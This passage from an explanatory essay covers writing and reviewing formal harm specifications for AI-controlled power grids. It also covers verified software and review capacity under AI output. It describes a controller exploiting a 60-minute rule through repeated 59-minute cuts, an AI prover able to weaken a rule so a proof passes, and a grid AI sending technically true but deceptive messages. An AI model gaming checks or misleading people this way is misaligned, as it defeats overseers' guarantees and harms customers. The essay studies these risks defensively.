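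The programme has revised the example without removing these difficulties. The sample predicate in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) is "Injured", which is narrower and easier to judge but wouldn't cover most power cuts. Dalrymple also added a reference to work on quantifying harm and listed adversarial minimisation and regret among the operations a specification language needs. The sample formula takes a plain average, so these operations would help with unknowns that have no probabilities. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann still gives the example of a limit on harm relative to doing nothing.

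### Rival accounts of harm

Philosophers have long tried to define harm, and one, Ben Bradley, concluded that the notion is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should be replaced. The most widely accepted definition is the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The thesis's formula applies this idea to a yes-or-no predicate.

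Richens and colleagues make the account quantitative. They give each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the person affected, and choose a default action as the baseline. An action's harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default action, or zero if she would have been no better off. Its benefit is how much worse off she would have been under the default, or zero if she would have been no worse off. They prove that an action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm.

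On the grid, with a utility of 1 for a scenario without harm and 0 for one with harm, the AI's expected benefit is 0.009 and its expected harm is 0.00015. The difference, 0.00885, is the fall in total harm. Richens and colleagues then add an adjustable penalty for harm. The AI remains preferable to doing nothing unless causing one harm is treated as at least 60 times as bad as failing to prevent one. The thesis's formula doesn't allow causing some harms to prevent others, whatever the ratio.

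They tried the method on a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Compared with the dose that maximised the average effect, a lower dose reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. This is a calculation within one simple model, but it suggests that counting harm separately may sometimes reduce it greatly with little loss of benefit. Graded utilities also solve the problem of the one-minute and three-day power cuts.

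In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm using a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could normally expect, instead of the default action used by Richens and colleagues. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level and some alternative action in the model would have led to a better one. They present a quantitative version, based on probabilistic causal models, in a separate paper.

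The two accounts can give different answers about whether the AI harmed someone when another cause would have produced the harm anyway. Suppose the AI disconnects a street at 6 pm to protect a transformer. A second later, a tree falls on the line that feeds the street, which would have cut off the residents for just as long.

A small causal model needs three rules:

- The tree falls whatever the AI does.
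- The tree cuts the supply only if the AI has not already done so.
- The street goes dark if either the AI or the tree cuts the supply.

If we remove the AI's action, the tree cuts the supply and the street is dark anyway. Under the thesis's formula, the action therefore did no harm, and the same is true under the basic definition in *Counterfactual harm*. Beckers and colleagues also let us hold other facts as they actually were when we remove the action. The tree did not actually cut the supply, because the line was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the AI's action, the street stays lit, so the AI's action caused the power cut and harmed the residents.

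An example from Beckers and colleagues is harder to dismiss as a technicality. A military drone bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have killed everyone in it, and most people would say the drone harmed the refugees. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a more complicated definition that follows particular causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths.

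The accounts also differ over a blackout that the AI could have prevented but didn't. Relative to doing nothing, the AI caused no harm. Under the causal definition, it did harm people if the default is that they have power and another of its available actions would have kept the power on. If this is true of all 1,000 scenarios in which a person came to harm either way, the controller caused 1,150 harms under the causal definition, compared with 150 under the thesis's formula.

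| What the AI does | Thesis's formula | Richens and colleagues, default "do nothing" | Beckers and colleagues, default "has power" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts off a street that would have kept its power | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| Cuts off a street just before a tree does | No harm | No harm, unless the modeller follows separate causal paths | Harm |
| Fails to prevent a blackout it could have prevented | No harm | No harm | Harm |
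| Turns a one-minute power cut into a three-day one | No harm | Harm | Harm |

With a default utility, a missed benefit counts as a harm only if it leaves someone below the default. Beckers and colleagues discuss a customer who leaves a waiter no tip. The waiter is harmed in the United States, where he can expect a tip, but not in much of Europe, where the default is no tip. They offer no general rule for choosing the default and regard this flexibility as an advantage because it shows what people are disagreeing about. For a specification library it is also a risk, since an author could make a controller look safe by setting the default low.

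Using a default action as the baseline also has a weakness, because an action that matches the default never counts as harmful. Suppose the default is to follow a hospital's clinical guidelines, and a doctor who follows them prescribes a drug to which the patient has a terrible, very rare allergic reaction. *Counterfactual harm* implies that the doctor did no harm, which Beckers and colleagues think is clearly wrong. Similarly, if the default were the grid's old rulebook, an AI that followed it exactly would be judged to have done no harm, even when the rulebook led to a blackout.

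The result also depends on which alternative actions the model includes. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car that it will hit in eight seconds. Its rules allow the driver ten seconds to react, so it steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and he suffers a milder injury than the collision would have caused. If the only alternative in the model is to carry on, the car harmed him but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. The driver claims that with a warning he could have avoided both the collision and the fence. If the model also includes "alert the driver" and his claim is right, the car strictly harmed him.

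Dalrymple and colleagues, including Halpern, sketch the causal definition in an appendix. They keep the default utility but simplify the test of causation, asking only whether the outcome would have been different under the alternative. Taken literally, this test would miss the falling-tree case. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and say that applying it within a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

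Richens and colleagues argue that the definition gives counterintuitive results in some cases and is too hard to compute except in small models, so they couldn't have used it for their continuous range of drug doses. Beckers and colleagues accept that the computation is intractable in general but expect the relevant models to have few variables. That seems plausible for a court examining one accident, but much less so for a proof about every possible day on a national grid.

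The graded comparison with a default action looks like the more practical starting point for a specification that a controller must meet before deployment. The causal definition would still be useful for checking the specification on small cases like the tree, where the full calculation is easy and the two definitions give different answers.

### Turning the idea into a definition

None of these theories defines what counts as a bad outcome on a particular grid. An author still has to write that definition, and Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to do it.

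The most direct approach is to write a rule by hand for one domain, such as "a customer comes to harm if the supply fails for more than three minutes". Engineers already write such rules for robots that must avoid collisions and for software in medical devices. The rules can be easier to write about the whole system than about one component. For example, nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to formalise. The weakness of these rules is that they can leave out circumstances that affect harm. A three-minute failure may be fine for a household with a freezer but far too long for one with a ventilator, and an engineer who reuses the rule for a hospital might not notice.

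The three-minute rule is also a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. Proxies can work well until someone optimises against them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A controller looks for the cheapest way to run the grid within its safety specification, even though it doesn't try to maximise the specification itself. If interruptions of up to three minutes don't count as harm, the controller may learn to cut off the same street for two minutes and 50 seconds every quarter of an hour. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate when the AI is good at planning.

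In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80, and her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that treats variability as a proxy for harm never makes the trade, although the trade can only help her. If the penalty on variability is large enough, the assistant shrinks or cancels the investment, because it can't distinguish losses it causes from ordinary market movements.

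They also consider objectives that depend only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, under mild conditions, for every such objective there is some change in the environment after which an optimiser may choose a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and caused less harm. Retraining in the new environment doesn't prevent this. The theorem assumes their definition of harm and doesn't show that such changes are common, but it is a reason not to drop the "do nothing" run merely to simplify a specification.

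Another option is a deliberately over-cautious rule. Instead of defining harm exactly, it forbids a broader set of actions that should include all the harmful ones. For instance, the AI might never be allowed to disconnect a customer. Some of the 9,000 harms would then no longer be prevented, because disconnecting one street for ten minutes is sometimes the only way to keep the power on in the rest of the city. The rule may also not be cautious enough, since a controller that never disconnects anyone can still injure a repair worker by switching a line back on.

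When a concept is too hard to write down, an author can train a neural network on examples to decide whether a situation counts as harm. But a proof then shows only that the network will not classify the outcome as harmful. If the network learned from customer complaints, it might miss harm to people who never complain. Dalrymple and colleagues report a related problem in research on learning human preferences, where most kinds of data do not determine a unique answer, even in unlimited amounts. Reviewers also usually cannot read the learned model, so they would have to judge it by its outputs.

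Finally, an AI system can assemble a definition from parts that people have audited. It might define serious harm by combining an entry for "lost supply" with one for "medically vulnerable customer". The result could be wrong even if each part was correct in its original setting. For example, the second entry might include only people who have joined a register, which many vulnerable people have not done. AI systems can also help find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having them criticise specifications and generate cases in which two candidate definitions give different results. Here, one such case would be an unregistered customer with a ventilator.

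### Deception and consent

Deception is harder to define than a power cut, which a meter can record. For example, the grid's AI might send car owners the message "Your area is at risk of a blackout tonight" to make them delay charging, when the risk is one in a million. A specification could forbid the AI from stating anything it believes to be false, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof about an AI's beliefs needs a reliable way to extract them, which is difficult with a black-box model. The specification could instead require each statement to be true according to the world model, but this message would pass, since there is always some risk of a blackout. The message is deceptive because of the belief it creates in the reader, so the world model would have to include that belief too.

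Consent is a problem even when the physical facts are clear. If two neighbours lose power for the same hour, but one had agreed to occasional interruptions in return for a cheaper tariff, only the other has an obvious complaint. A predicate that depends only on voltages and currents gives the same result for both. The world model has to include the contract, and even that is only a proxy for consent. A landlord may have signed it without the tenant ever seeing it, or the customer may have cancelled by phone and nobody updated the database. A default utility is one way to express the difference, because a customer who has actually agreed to interruptions can expect a slightly less reliable supply.

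### What a harm entry should record

The failures above suggest a minimum for any entry that defines harm. This is what it might look like for a neighbourhood of 1,000 households:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Scope | Power supply to 1,000 named households, over one day; no hospitals or home ventilators |
| Baseline | The operators' written procedures, in a stated version, plus a list of the other actions open to the controller |
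| Excluded harms | Damage from low voltage, injuries to repair workers, misleading messages |
| Threshold | Less than a 10⁻⁴ chance per day that any household loses supply for more than three minutes because of the controller |
| Known disputed cases | The falling tree; a preventable blackout; a tenant whose landlord agreed to interruptions |

The scope should include the number of people and the period, because the threshold has no fixed meaning without them. A team using the entry for a city of a million households must either recalculate the threshold or accept a much stricter one for each household. The entry should also record who approved the threshold.

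Without the list of excluded harms, an engineer who finds a library entry called "Harmed" will probably assume that it includes injuries. If it doesn't, a narrower name such as "LostSupply" would be safer, because the engineer would then know to look for another entry for repair workers.

For each disputed case, the author should record what the definition implies and why someone might disagree, which also gives reviewers examples to test. The author doesn't always have to choose between rival definitions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications together, so a controller could have to satisfy two definitions of harm at once. It could then run only if it met the stricter one. In the million scenarios above, the controller would need to reduce its harms from 150 to fewer than 100 under the thesis's formula, and from 1,150 to fewer than 100 if preventable blackouts also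 count.

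## Reviewing a single entry

After an author writes a harm entry, someone else has to judge whether it expresses what people meant. ARIA has not published a procedure for this, so the seven steps here adapt checks from formal mathematics and software verification to a grid.

Suppose a world model records whether each customer has power in every minute of the day. An author proposes this entry, with the comment "protects customers from serious loss of supply":

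SeriousBlackout(v): customer v has no supply for more than 60 minutes in a row.

Requirement: the probability that the controller causes a SeriousBlackout for anyone is below 10⁻⁴ per day.

When supply is short, a controller can meet this requirement by repeatedly cutting off a street's power for 59 minutes and restoring it for one. The street would have no power for 1,416 of the day's 1,440 minutes, but SeriousBlackout would never be true, so a certificate for the controller would be valid.

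### Restate the rule in plain words

The reviewer starts with the formal text, without the author's comment. A neutral label such as P1 should replace the name SeriousBlackout, because the name also suggests what the text means. The reviewer writes down what P1 means, and only then compares this reading with the author's explanation.

A careful reviewer would write "the customer's supply is off for more than an hour without a break". An author who had meant an hour in total would notice the mistake on reading "without a break". But an author who believed that only long blackouts matter would agree with the restatement, and the review would miss the 59-minute cuts, because this step checks the text against the author's intention and doesn't check the intention itself.

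Language models can do a version of this step. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) compared a model-based check with review by human experts. They used miniF2F, a set of 488 mathematics problems written in both ordinary language and Lean, a formal language for computer-checked proofs. An AI system called Herald translated the ordinary-language problems into Lean. One model then translated each result back into English, and another judged whether it matched the original problem. The judge accepted about 97% of the translations, while Lean experts accepted 63% in one half of the set and 70% in the other.

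The number of attempts may explain part of the gap. Herald had up to 128 tries at each problem, and the experts looked only at the first try that Lean could compile. When Herald had a single try, the judge accepted slightly less than the experts did in the first half (50% against 55%). A drafter that can keep resubmitting needs only one mistaken acceptance to get a wrong draft through, so a library should record how many drafts an AI system submitted before one passed.

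### Check types and units

A type is the kind of thing a symbol stands for, such as a customer or a number of minutes. If the world model counted time in five-minute steps and the author wrote "60" to mean 60 minutes, the rule would permit blackouts of up to five hours. Software can detect this mistake if every number's type includes its unit.

Other mistakes compile without errors. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose the author calculates the length of a blackout by subtracting its start from its end, both in minutes since midnight. A four-hour blackout from 10 pm to 2 am then has a length of 120 − 1,320, which Lean evaluates to 0. Lean's default settings can also turn a mistyped name into a new variable, and the author may notice only when a proof is impossible or suspiciously easy.

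For *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) wrote programs that search Lean statements for such hazards. The programs flag a subtraction or division unless they can prove it harmless. They produced 4,833 warnings across five collections of problems in 13 variants, and nearly half concerned division by zero or subtraction that stops at zero. Many warnings were false alarms because the programs could not recognise every safeguard an author had used.

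The blackout rule passes this check because sixty minutes is a valid duration. A type checker cannot detect that the rule measures the wrong thing.

### Look for a vacuous proof

The reviewer next looks for one day that satisfies all the entry's assumptions and another, however unlikely, that violates its requirement. If no day satisfies the assumptions, they contradict each other and every requirement follows from them. If no day violates the requirement, it excludes nothing.

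Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a contradiction of this kind in an early version of CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems. A statement assumed that a repeating sequence had no period smaller than N, but under the formal definition a smaller one always existed. A prover could derive the conclusion from this contradiction without doing the intended mathematics. A grid entry would have the same fault if it assumed both that reserve power stations always cover demand and that the evening has a shortage.

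The reviewer should also list the entry's axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If the entry included an axiom that the charging switch never fails, every proof that imports the entry could use it.

For the blackout rule, a reviewer can easily find a day that satisfies the assumptions, such as an ordinary winter day, and a day that violates the requirement, such as one with a two-hour blackout. A proof about the rule therefore establishes something, although far less than customers would want.

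### Try good and bad days

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) surveys ways to check that a program's specification matches what its user wants. Lahiri writes that the basic difficulty is that only the user can say whether it does. Examples with known answers can still reveal a lot about a specification. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it accepts every correct example ("sound" has a different meaning in "sound abstraction"), and defines its completeness as the share of deliberately corrupted examples that it rejects.

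For the blackout rule, a reviewer might collect these days:

| Day | What people want | Result under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No interruption | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| One cut of 10 minutes | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| One cut of 70 minutes for repairs, agreed with the customer | Acceptable | Harm |
| One cut of three hours | Harm | Harm |
| 24 cuts of 59 minutes | Harm | Acceptable |

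The rule is not sound, because it treats the agreed repair as harm. If we count the last two days as spoiled versions of a normal day, the rule's completeness is 50%.

Whether this step exposes the 59-minute cuts depends on who writes the examples. A reviewer who has just read the rule will probably try 59 and 61 minutes, and may accept both results because they agree with the number in the text. Someone who has lived through rotating power cuts is more likely to list a day of repeated short ones. The step can only find problems that occur to someone writing the examples, so at least some examples should come from people who haven't seen the rule.

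Lahiri gives a case in which such tests found an error that experts had missed. GPT-4 had written a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Across the evaluation, the tests found five errors that human labelling had missed, of which three were wrong labels and two were inconsistent specifications.

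### Read counterexamples and sample days

A solver can also search for cases. The reviewer states a belief, such as "under this rule, nobody loses power for more than two hours a day", and the solver looks for a day that satisfies the rule but contradicts the belief. If asked for the worst day the rule permits, the solver would find one with 1,417 minutes without power. The rule forbids only cuts longer than 60 minutes, so that day would consist of cuts of up to 60 minutes with one minute of power between them. This exposes the flaw, but only if the reviewer thinks to ask about total time.

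Simulated days with the trained controller can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. But if the controller makes 59-minute cuts only during shortages, and shortages happen on one day in 1,000, a random sample of 100 days has about a 90% chance of including no shortages. The reviewer should ask for a separate sample of days with shortages. Neither sample can reveal harm that the world model doesn't represent, such as medicine that spoils in a warm fridge.

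People may also judge concrete cases better than formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that writes several candidate programs for a request, finds an input on which they disagree and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the idea would suit a grid specification. A tool could describe a day with two 50-minute power cuts and ask the reviewer whether the customer came to harm. The answer would help the reviewer choose between "over an hour in a row" and "over an hour in total".

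### Compare with an independent version

A second author now writes the rule from the same plain-language brief without seeing the first version. If this author writes "more than 60 minutes in total", the two versions give different results for the day with two 50-minute cuts, and the authors have to discuss which version they want. Comparing the versions catches mistakes that only one author made. It won't help if both authors copied the one-hour limit from the same regulation, and two drafts from the same AI model may also share errors.

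Showing that two versions agree can take substantial work. The original version of ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate mathematics problems, spelled out the definition of a "perfect set", while a later version used one from Lean's mathematics library. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a mathematician would use the two interchangeably on paper, but in Lean somebody has to prove them equivalent first.

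Cryptographers have used independent models to improve a published specification. Cryspen's *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* describes how researchers used two verification tools, ProVerif and CryptoVerif, to model PQXDH, the procedure by which two users of the Signal messaging app agree on their first secret key. They found no serious design flaw, but found imprecise passages and a theoretical attack in which one kind of public key could pass for another. They confirmed that Signal's implementation at the time was not vulnerable to the attack, and worked with Signal's developers to improve the specification. A model that gave the two kinds of key separate types from the start could have ruled out the attack by assumption, so the type check in the second step would not have found it.

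### Change the entry and rerun the tests

Finally, the reviewer makes small changes to the entry and checks whether any test fails. Suppose the author supplied only three tests: a day with no interruption, a day with a 10-minute cut and a day with a three-hour cut.

| Change to the rule | Does a test fail? |
| --- | --- |
| 60 minutes becomes 5 | Yes, the 10-minute cut now counts as harm |
| 60 minutes becomes 120 | No |
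| "More than 60" becomes "60 or more" | No |
| "In a row" becomes "in total" | No |

Three changes survive, so the tests don't support those parts of the rule. The last one shows that no test distinguishes one long interruption from many short ones, which should lead the reviewer to the 59-minute cuts. The reviewer still has to decide which version is right. This method also can't find a requirement that is missing altogether, since no small change to a rule about minutes will turn it into one about low voltage.

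### Repair the rule and start again

The obvious repair, allowing at most 60 minutes without power per calendar day, would let a controller cut off a street from 11 pm to 1 am, because only 60 minutes of the outage would fall on each day. The original rule would have caught that two-hour blackout.

Counting over any 24-hour period closes this gap, but still allows 60 separate one-minute cuts. The author could also limit the number of cuts, but the rule would still miss a cut lasting a few seconds, because the world model records supply only by the minute.

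Each repair therefore needs another full review, with the earlier examples kept as tests. The author also has to decide how many short power cuts are as bad as one long one. Counterexamples can't settle this, because it is a judgement about people's lives.

### Error rates in statements that people had already used

The closest measurements of what reviewers miss come from mathematics. Researchers use the collections in this table to compare AI provers, and some of the statements had circulated for years.

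| Collection | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| miniF2F, 488 problems | Manual comparison of every formal and informal statement | Mismatches in more than half; 169 formal statements simpler than the original problem; 16 unprovable |
| FormalMath, 5,560 statements | Automated search | 141 certified faults |
| ProofNet, 371 statements | Automated search | 5 certified faults, and 1 in a version that people had corrected |
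| ProverBench, 325 statements | Automated search | 208 certified faults, 199 of them involving axioms |
| CombiBench, 100 statements | Automated search | 1 certified fault |

The manual figures come from Ospanov and colleagues and the automated ones from Ammanamanchi and colleagues. A fault is certified if a program can supply machine-checkable evidence of it, for example that a statement is false or vacuous. One statement can have several faults, so the 141 in FormalMath affect at most about 2.5% of its statements. The share with errors of any kind could be higher, because certification would miss errors like the one in the blackout rule, where a statement is true and provable but not what its author meant.

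The manual figure of more than half is broad because it includes problems that asked for an answer the formal version had already filled in. That matters for a competition but would not always matter in a safety specification. The 16 unprovable statements are clearer mistakes. An earlier team had reported fixing five theorems that errors had made unprovable, but a systematic check could still find faults in this widely used collection.

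The corrected versions may also have faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report eight certified faults, including three counterexamples, in each of the two versions that Ospanov and colleagues published. Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a formal proof for every corrected problem. A theorem can't have both a valid proof and a counterexample, so either the two teams examined different copies or one of the reports is wrong.

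A statement that is too weak is more dangerous for a library than one that is too strong. If a statement is so strong that it is false, the prover fails, which gives an engineer a reason to look for the mistake. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, so the engineer gets no such signal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements that two provers had failed to prove. One prover then proved three of the corrected statements, and the other proved two. In one part of miniF2F, the prover Goedel-V2 solved 31 of 36 heavily simplified problems, but only 19 after Ospanov and colleagues restored the intended difficulty.

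A surprisingly easy proof is a reason to reread the entry. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how the AI system Aristotle resolved a formal version of Problem 124, an open question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The statement was weaker than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until the system found a trivial proof. In Problem 480, somebody had written m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0. Collections of unsolved problems, such as Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, are especially prone to such mistakes because there is no accepted proof to compare with the formal statement.

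In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its FrontierMath benchmark. The problems are written in ordinary language, so the figure indicates how often difficult questions can contain errors, but not how often people make mistakes when formalising them.

Reviewers of a grid specification might do better than these figures suggest, since they would probably spend longer on each entry than the makers of a benchmark with thousands of statements. But their task is also harder, because reasonable people can disagree about whether a planned power cut is harmful, whereas a mathematics problem usually has an agreed meaning.

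AI can help find the mismatches, but it also raises many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on 92 problems, asking about six kinds of error in each. The model detected 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so a reviewer would dismiss about three warnings for every real error. The researchers had chosen problems with known errors, so the share of false alarms in an ordinary library could be higher.

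### Bugs in verified software

In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three distributed systems, in which several computers work together, whose developers had proved them correct. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols at the centre of the proofs. Three were in the specifications. Most of the rest were where verified code met ordinary software, such as the code that handled files and network messages, because the proofs had relied on false assumptions about that software.

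Reviewers need to check the assumptions against examples and counterexamples, as they do the requirement. For example, a proof about an electricity grid controller might assume that a switch opens whenever it receives an order. The reviewer should ask what happens if the order arrives twice or the switch sticks.

Later work has automated parts of the procedure. IronSpec, which Goldweber and colleagues presented in 2024, combines automatic sanity checks, small proofs about expected behaviour and deliberate changes to specifications. The researchers tried it on 14 specifications, six of them from real verified systems, and found ten bugs, including at least one in each of those six systems. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers' own reading of their specifications had not been enough.

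According to Lahiri, software can now test some specifications that contain phrases such as "for every element", even when a computer can't run them directly, and language models can write useful checks. On a benchmark of real bugs in Java projects, conditions that the models wrote for a program's output caught one bug in eight, including some that an established tool had missed.

Most of this work still concerns short programs with a clear input and output. Lahiri asks what such a condition would mean for a program that responds to events as they arrive, as a grid controller does. He also says that existing tools have trouble with definitions that refer to themselves. For now, the methods suit a small entry such as SeriousBlackout better than a complete specification for a national grid.

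### The Signal proof

The largest recent example of human review combined with AI proof comes from Google DeepMind. On 10 November 2026, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* that AI agents had verified the core cryptographic protections in Signal's code, down to the machine instructions. WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same protocol.

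In the technical paper *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) list the security properties they proved. One is forward secrecy, which means stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after an attacker loses access.

The team chose the scope of the work and guided an AI agent that helped them write the specifications. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification. Other agents then wrote the proofs. Agents also audited the work and marked about 1% of the codebase for people to look at again. The whole process took four weeks.

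The proof agents could not make their task easier by changing the specification, because the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved version. A specification library needs the same protection. Without it, an AI system that failed to prove the blackout rule could change the rule's 60 minutes to 600.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and definitions of how the processor works. The kernel can check about 250 lines for each line that people have to trust. But 26,000 lines are still a lot to review, and a mistake could affect everything that depends on them. Chaudhuri and colleagues have published their Lean files, so outsiders can examine the definitions and try their own cases.

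The team also put two bugs that had already been fixed back into a separate copy of Signal's code, and in both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specification excludes those two mistakes, but two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. According to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it covered.

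Libnanews' *Signal* sets out the limits of the result. The proof covers a version of Signal's shared code for one type of processor running Linux, not the whole app on every phone, and it relies on assumptions about what the lowest-level cryptographic operations do. The label "post-quantum" could also lead an engineer who reuses the entry to expect protection that the specification doesn't include. The protocol's handshake is meant to keep messages secret from a future quantum computer, but its method of confirming who is at the other end still relies on an older kind of assumption.

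Signal is also easier to specify than harm on a power grid. Cryptographers have precise, widely studied definitions of secrecy, and a processor's manufacturer documents what each instruction does. The reviewers of SeriousBlackout have no comparable reference for deciding how many 59-minute power cuts a household should have to accept.

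## Reviewing more entries than people can read

Experts could review the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proof because the project had a fixed scope. A shared library would keep receiving new entries and changes to old ones. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann argues that trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. She wants a small team of people to "reliably steer, audit, and trust the work of a much larger agent fleet". These two ideas are in tension because automation leaves people with the work that a proof checker can't do, and faster agents produce more of it. Ammann lists how much AI can help as an open question, since that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are.

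### Tools for the reviewers

ARIA proposes to address this with better software for reviewers. Ammann lists six kinds of tool, and this table shows four of them with invented examples from the grid.

| Tool | What it should help people do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authoring | Write models and specifications with an AI assistant, moving between plain language, formal text and diagrams | An engineer draws a switch, and the assistant writes the Markov chain for it |
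| Elicitation | Express goals and unstated knowledge, including knowledge that several people hold between them | An interview reveals that repair crews never work alone at night |
| Auditing | Find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions in a draft | The tool shows a day with 24 power cuts of 59 minutes each |
| Oversight | Follow work that moves much faster than people are used to, and trace the reasons for each choice | A list of the week's 500 changes starts with one that altered a definition of harm |

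The other two kinds would help teams update models and specifications as they learn more, and monitor running systems. The February 2025 call for proposals also covers tools for inspecting proven guarantees and simulated days. The oversight tools need the most careful testing because they influence what people don't read. If the software puts a dangerous change at the bottom of the list, every reviewer may miss it.

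HASH, which leads this part of the programme, has released an early elicitation tool called *Brunch*. It interviews a user in several phases and turns a rough project idea into a structured specification with acceptance criteria. In the documentation, HASH describes the software as immature and does not yet recommend using it. CatColab, the Topos Institute's shared modelling tool, was also experimental at its February 2025 release.

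In *HASH* (2026), an interview ARIA published in June, HASH's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, and its chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, explain why good interfaces are hard to design. Vilkinsons says a supply chain that looks like a 10-step process may have 50 steps and 20 branches, and different users need different levels of detail. A reviewer who sees only the 10-step version can't notice a mistake in the other 40 steps. Morinan adds that it can take a while to discover that two people mean completely different things by "specification".

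HASH is running pilots with companies, but neither the interview nor HASH's account reports a measured test with users. The 2025 call doesn't require a test of how many errors reviewers find. It measures success by other funded teams' ratings of the tools' relevance, usefulness and performance. In deciding whether to continue funding after 12 months, ARIA planned to consider how well each team could identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. User reviews can show whether a tool is pleasant and fast, but users can't report the mistakes they failed to notice. To measure those, somebody would have to plant known faults in entries and count how many reviewers find with and without the tool.

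### A backlog of 400 patches a week

Suppose a library has 30 reviewers who each give it 10 hours a week, and reviewing a patch takes three hours. Together they can review 100 patches a week. If AI agents propose 500 a week, the backlog grows by 400 every week. After ten weeks, 4,000 patches are waiting, and a patch joining the end of the queue will wait 40 weeks.

| Arrangement | Patches reviewed per week | Weekly growth in backlog |
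| --- | --- | --- |
| One reader, three hours per patch | 100 | 400 |
| Two readers, three hours each | 50 | 450 |
| One reader, with a tool that halves the time | 200 | 300 |
| One reader, 36 minutes per patch | 500 | 0 |

A second reader would catch some mistakes the first missed, but would halve the library's capacity. Even a tool that made everyone twice as fast would leave more than half of the patches unread. The library could instead recruit 120 more reviewers, but they would need to understand both formal languages and electricity grids, and the agents' output might double again before they were trained.

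In thirty-six minutes, a reviewer might restate a short rule and try it on a few example days, but could rarely complete all seven steps of a careful review. A library that cleared its queue at this pace would probably approve entries that nobody had properly examined.

### What is left to review in Mathlib

Mathlib, the main shared library of mathematics in Lean, is a useful comparison because Lean already checks all its proofs, but people still have to judge whether each proposed change fits the rest of the library, follows its conventions and is worth keeping. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *MathlibPR* that the library contains over 1.9 million lines from more than 500 contributors. According to the Mathlib Initiative's 2026 roadmap, which they cite, human review is the main constraint on the library's growth. About 300 pull requests (changes submitted for review) were waiting, with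 a median wait of around two weeks.

Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counts 53 reviewers for 230,000 theorems and 116,000 definitions, many of them generated automatically. Only 26 of the reviewers are maintainers, who can accept a contribution. The Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* invites anybody to help with reviewing, and experienced reviewers can recommend a change to the maintainers. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, reports that about a third of recently accepted changes had such a recommendation first. A specification library could also share out the reading while leaving the final decision to a small group.

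Xie and colleagues' data also suggest that work often remains after a contribution passes the automatic checks. Of the 11,409 accepted contributions, 3,687, or about a third, had an earlier version that passed the checks before the contributor revised it. Many of these revisions may only have improved names or documentation, and contributors may have made some without any prompting.

A queue of 300 is small compared with the 4,000 in the invented example, but AI may be making it longer. *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, a post on the personal blog thequantummilkman, says that the number of open pull requests is growing, partly because of AI coding tools.

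### When a company doubled its output

The clearest measurements of review under this kind of pressure come from ordinary software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer using AI. It analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

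| Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because more people were also contributing, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. So each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests.

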